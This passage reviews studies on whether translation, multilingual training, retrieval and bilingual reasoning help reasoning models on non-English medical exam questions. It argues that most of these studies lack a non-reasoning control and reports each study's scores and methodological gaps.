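
If a reasoning model loses its advantage because it is weak in a language or lacks medical knowledge, supplying what is missing should restore the advantage. Researchers have tried translation, extra training and retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. All three can raise scores on medical questions, and training in thirteen languages raised one model's score by 25 points. But most of these studies did not check whether a non-reasoning model would gain as much from the same help, so their higher scores are not evidence that the reasoning advantage was restored.

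### The control that most studies lack

Let N and R be the scores of a matched non-reasoning and reasoning model, and N′ and R′ their scores with help. The help restores some of the advantage only if

R′ − N′ > R − N.

Testing whether missing knowledge limits the benefit of reasoning requires scoring both models with and without relevant documents. Suppose that on medical questions in Swahili, the non-reasoning model scores 40% and the reasoning model 45% without documents, and the reasoning model scores 60% with them. If the non-reasoning model scores 55% with the same documents, the advantage is still 5 points, and the documents just made the questions easier for both. If it scores only 48%, the advantage has grown to 12 points, which suggests that missing knowledge had limited the benefit of reasoning.

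Translating questions into English can raise a model's score even without reasoning. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Arabic medical exam questions and on English versions produced by Google Translate. The models could write at most four tokens, enough for the letter of an option. Llama 3.3 70B scored 42.1% in Arabic and 57.6% in English, and Med42-70B, a medical model, scored 33.6% and 53.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 62% to 63% in both languages.

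A reasoning model that gained 15 points from these translations would therefore be no further ahead of Llama than before. Abouzahir and colleagues did not test any model with thinking on, and the mathematics experiments with supplied and selective translation tested only reasoning models, so neither compares the gains of reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### Training in thirteen languages

Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-MED*, tried to supply the language through training. They started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models of five sizes and worked in four steps:

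1. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions in thirteen languages, using MedlinePlus, a US government health website. The team dropped questions that three small models all answered correctly, and GPT-4o turned the rest into open questions with one right answer. Native speakers and medical experts checked the results. This left 15,774 questions, a fifth of them for testing.
2. GPT-4o wrote solutions that reason mainly in English, mix in words from the question's language, and end with an answer in that language. The Qwen models learned to imitate these solutions.
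3. The models then went through reinforcement learning, writing 16 answers to each question. The reward was 0.65 × correctness + 0.30 × language + 0.05 × format. GPT-4.1 judged correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two parts were either 0 or 1. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore earned 0.70, and a wrong answer in the right language earned 0.35.
4. The languages entered the reinforcement learning in three stages. French, Japanese, Spanish and Vietnamese came first, then Bengali, Korean, Thai and Turkish, and finally Amharic, Hausa, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. This order follows how well a Qwen model reasoned in each language beforehand, which is why Hindi comes in the last group. To limit forgetting, 85% of the material in each later stage came from the stages before it.

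| Model | Correct, original | Correct, after imitation only | Correct, after all steps | In the right language, original → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 29.56% | 50.03% | 54.35% | 25.4% → 85.2% |
| 32B | 49.69% | 66.34% | 70.04% | 41.5% → 95.0% |

The closest competitor was HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, which scored 46.86% with 8 billion parameters and 66.67% with 70 billion. Some commercial models did better than any of these. GPT-5-mini scored 80.6%, and Claude 3 Haiku, a non-reasoning model from 2024, scored 73.3%. (Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.6%, which probably reflects a fault in the test setup and not its medical ability.)

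The gains were largest in languages where the original model scored near zero. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0% to 35.7% in Swahili and from 0% to 40.9% in Yoruba, but only from 67.9% to 77.9% in French and from 66.7% to 70.5% in Vietnamese. Judging by the scores, each language was probably tested on only 75 to 140 questions, so the gains in French and Vietnamese could be due to chance.

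Most of the improvement came from the imitation step. Onyame and colleagues also trained a version on long multilingual reasoning without deliberately mixing languages, and at 7 billion parameters it scored only 30.05%. This fits the earlier evidence that models lose accuracy when they have to think in a low-resource language. However, the researchers give too little detail about this version's training data to rule out other differences.

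The evidence on the order of languages is harder to interpret. When the team reversed the order to begin with the low-resource languages, the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 36.58%, 13 points below its score before any reinforcement learning. Either the reversed training harmed the model or that run differed in some other way, so the 18-point difference between the two orders does not reliably measure what the better order adds.

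The study did not include a control Qwen model trained on the same questions with only the final answers. Every version in the study learned from long reasoning, or was at least prompted to produce it during training. Training on answers alone might have helped considerably, as reinforcement learning without reasoning traces did on trivia questions.

Results on other exams provide indirect evidence. None of the four languages below was among the thirteen, although the training solutions contained a lot of English.

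| Exam and language | 7B, original → trained | 32B, original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| MMedBench, Russian | 53.5% → 66.0% | 72.0% → 80.0% |
| MedExpQA, Italian | 34.4% → 47.2% | 64.8% → 72.6% |
| MedQA, simplified Chinese | 73.0% → 70.0% | 84.0% → 81.0% |
| MedQA, English | 50.5% → 51.5% | 63.0% → 64.0% |
| MedExpQA, English | 54.4% → 53.6% | 72.8% → 72.2% |

Most of these scores are consistent with tests of 125 to 200 questions, so differences of less than about 10 points could be chance. Still, neither model improved noticeably in English on either exam. Better medical reasoning or more medical knowledge should have raised the English scores too, just as training on medical reasoning traces raised the m1 model's MedQA score by 11 points. The training seems mainly to have helped the models do in other languages what they could already do in English. A non-reasoning model might benefit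 just as much.

The smallest model's results on these exams provide little evidence about either explanation. Its score on the English MedExpQA rose from 1.4% to 44.8%, but guessing among the five options would score 20%, so the original model must usually have failed to give an answer the marking program could read.

### Medical traces with an answer-only control

Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, ran the control that *CURE-MED* lacks. They translated questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, which is based on Indian exams, into Italian and Spanish. For each question, a program found the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia's medical articles in the question's language. Qwen3-32B then wrote a reasoning trace from the question, the options, a condensed version of the passages and the correct answer. Fewer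 than 5% of the traces still ended in a wrong answer, and the team discarded them.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B in four ways. The averages below for each language and exam are calculated from their scores. The overall average also includes MedExpQA, a third exam they kept out of training.

| Training data | Italian | English | Spanish | MedQA | MedMCQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 49.2% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 53.4% | 49.3% | 51.6% |
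| With reasoning traces | 51.7% | 60.1% | 51.1% | 58.4% | 49.3% | 54.3% |
| With traces based on Wikipedia | 53.4% | 65.2% | 51.5% | 59.4% | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| The same, all three languages together | 52.9% | 65.3% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 57.6% |

Training on the traces instead of on answers alone added 2.5 points in Italian, 2.7 in English and 2.8 in Spanish, so the advantage was about the same even when the model learned to reason in Italian or Spanish. All three are high-resource languages, so we can't infer from these results what would happen in Swahili. The 2.7-point average also overstates the effect of reasoning itself, because the traces contain medical facts from a larger model that were missing from the answer-only training data.

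Results differed more between exams than between languages. Plain traces added 5 points on MedQA, which has many long patient cases, and nothing on MedMCQA, which has more short factual questions. Traces based on Wikipedia added 3 more points on MedMCQA but only 1 more on MedQA. This is consistent with missing facts limiting the model on MedMCQA. But the study has no model trained on the same Wikipedia passages and answers without the reasoning, so the extra points may come from the facts alone.

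Ferrazzi and colleagues also supplied traces without training, by adding two worked examples to the prompt. Ten open-weight models scored an average of 5.8 points higher than with examples that gave only questions and answers. But the question-and-answer prompt forbade reasoning, while the worked-example prompt asked for it, so the traces weren't the only difference. The examples were the two training questions most similar to the test question, so they could contain useful facts. With randomly chosen examples, the gain on MedQA fell from about 8 points to 4.7, so more than half of it didn't depend on supplying relevant facts. This second test left out the largest model.

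Eleven doctors reviewed 75 of the trained model's answers and concluded that limited medical knowledge was its main weakness, although the paper gives no counts. In one case, a patient had sore joints, red eyes, a psoriasis-like rash and erosions on the penis after a risky sexual contact. The model considered Reiter's syndrome, the correct diagnosis, but rejected it on the false premise that the syndrome does not usually cause such skin problems, which are classic signs of it. The rest of its reasoning followed from this error, and it chose syphilis.

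### Searching with the model's own reasoning

Supplying documents helps only if the search finds the right ones, and a patient's symptoms may share few words with the page about the disease. In *RAR²*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a question about an infant with weak arms who doesn't move its legs. The relevant documents are about infant botulism, a term the question doesn't contain. A model that first thinks about possible causes may write the term down, and the program can then search for it.

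One experiment compared searches based on the question with searches based on the model's thinking. In both cases, a word-matching search program picked 32 passages from a collection of 30.4 million medical documents, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used them to answer. Searching with the thinking led to scores 4.8 points higher on average. Searching with the question left accuracy unchanged or lowered it on most of the exams.

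Qwen averaged 47.2% on six English exams without documents and 54.3% with documents found through its own thinking. Training raised the second figure to 60.5%. The team sampled several lines of thinking for each question and trained the model to prefer those that led to a correct answer both with and without the documents. They also trained it to prefer correct final answers over wrong ones. Training on only the first preference gave 58.0%, and on only the second, 58.9%.

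These results don't show whether reasoning models benefit more from documents, because Xu and colleagues gave none to the two medical reasoning models they tested, m1 and HuatuoGPT-o1. HuatuoGPT-o1 averaged 54.2%, the same as the untrained Qwen with documents. The m1 score also looks too low. On MedQA, m1 scored 64.3% in this study but 75.8% in its developers' tests, so something in the setup may have lowered its score.

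The study also lacks the opposite control, in which Qwen would receive the same documents but answer immediately. Qwen reasoned step by step after it received the documents, so its score reflects reasoning at two points. The missing control could have separated the benefit of finding the right facts from the benefit of reasoning about them.

### Reasoning in two languages and merging the results

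Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MED-COREASONER*, combined the two remedies in a system that needs no training. They assumed that models reason more reliably in English but hold some medical knowledge, such as local terms and guidelines, more accurately in the local language. For a question in Italian, the system works like this:

1. The model translates the question into English. It then reasons about the English version and, separately, about the Italian one.
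2. It reduces each line of reasoning to an ordered list of medical concepts. For a patient with frostbite, the English list might run from severe frostbite to dry gangrene to cellulitis.
3. A program merges the lists, starting from the English one. It measures how similar each Italian concept is in meaning to every English concept. If the highest similarity is above 0.5, it inserts the Italian concept next to its closest match.
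4. A search in both languages finds relevant passages in the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work. For African languages, the collection also includes other translated health texts.
5. The model writes the final answer in Italian, using the question, the merged list and the passages.

The merging rule works against its purpose because it adds an Italian concept to the list only if it resembles an English one, which excludes local ideas that have no English counterpart. The merged list also seems to matter less than you would expect from the design. When the team deliberately matched three French concepts to the wrong English ones, accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 76.7%, and with ten wrong matches it was still 75.5%.

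Gao and colleagues report an average gain of about 5%. The table shows some of the results on 687 health questions from MMLU-ProX, first for the model alone and then for it inside the system.

| Model | French | Chinese | Swahili | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.7% → 73.2% | 67.4% → 71.9% | 61.9% → 69.1% | 67.9% → 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.8% → 77.4% | 71.3% → 76.6% | 67.9% → 76.0% | 71.4% → 77.4% |
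| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% → 74.5% | 66.8% → 71.9% | 51.7% → 68.9% | 65.2% → 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.7% → 66.4% | 61.9% → 64.9% | 27.2% → 39.0% | 56.4% → 61.7% |

All four models gained most in Swahili. On the medical questions in Global-MMLU, the average gains were smaller, ranging from 1.8 points for Qwen3-30B to 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3-30B gained nothing in Swahili on these questions.

To test the system on other tasks, the team built MultiMed-X, which has 350 items in each of seven languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai, Yoruba and Zulu. Of these, 200 are health questions that need a long answer. In the other 150, the model must judge whether a statement follows from a biomedical text. Physicians and senior medical students corrected the machine translations. GPT-4o graded the long answers, which passed if they scored at least 4 out of 5 for both overall quality and safety.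 With the system, GPT-5.1's pass rate rose from 81.0% to 91.0% in Yoruba and from 88.5% to 94.5% in Swahili, but only from 90.5% to 93.5% in Chinese. Gains on the statement task were at most about 5 points in any language, too small to distinguish from chance with 150 items.

Gao and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Removing the English reasoning particularly hurt exam scores in lower-resource languages. For long answers in the three African languages, removing the local-language reasoning usually did the most harm. Retrieval brought modest and uneven gains, and exam scores in Italian and Swahili were slightly higher without it. English reasoning therefore seems to have helped more than extra medical text on the Swahili exam questions. However, removing a language's reasoning also removed the documents in that language, so the test doesn't fully separate their effects.

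These experiments also partly supply the missing control, because they include both GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and GPT-5.1, a reasoning model run at low effort. GPT-4o inside the system did about as well as GPT-5.1 alone. GPT-5.1 gained somewhat more from the system, and its lead over GPT-4o grew from 3.5 to 5.5 points on MMLU-ProX and from 2.3 to 4.4 on Global-MMLU. The system may have partly restored the reasoning model's advantage, but a change of 2 points is small for tests of this size, and the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

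The system also makes GPT-4o write out its reasoning in two languages, so GPT-4o can no longer be treated as a model that answers without reasoning. Ordinary retrieval with a step-by-step prompt, apparently also on GPT-4o, averaged 69.9% on MMLU-ProX, about halfway between GPT-4o alone and the full system. A proper test would give one hybrid model the same translation and documents with thinking on and off, and keep the thinking-off version from writing anything before its answer.
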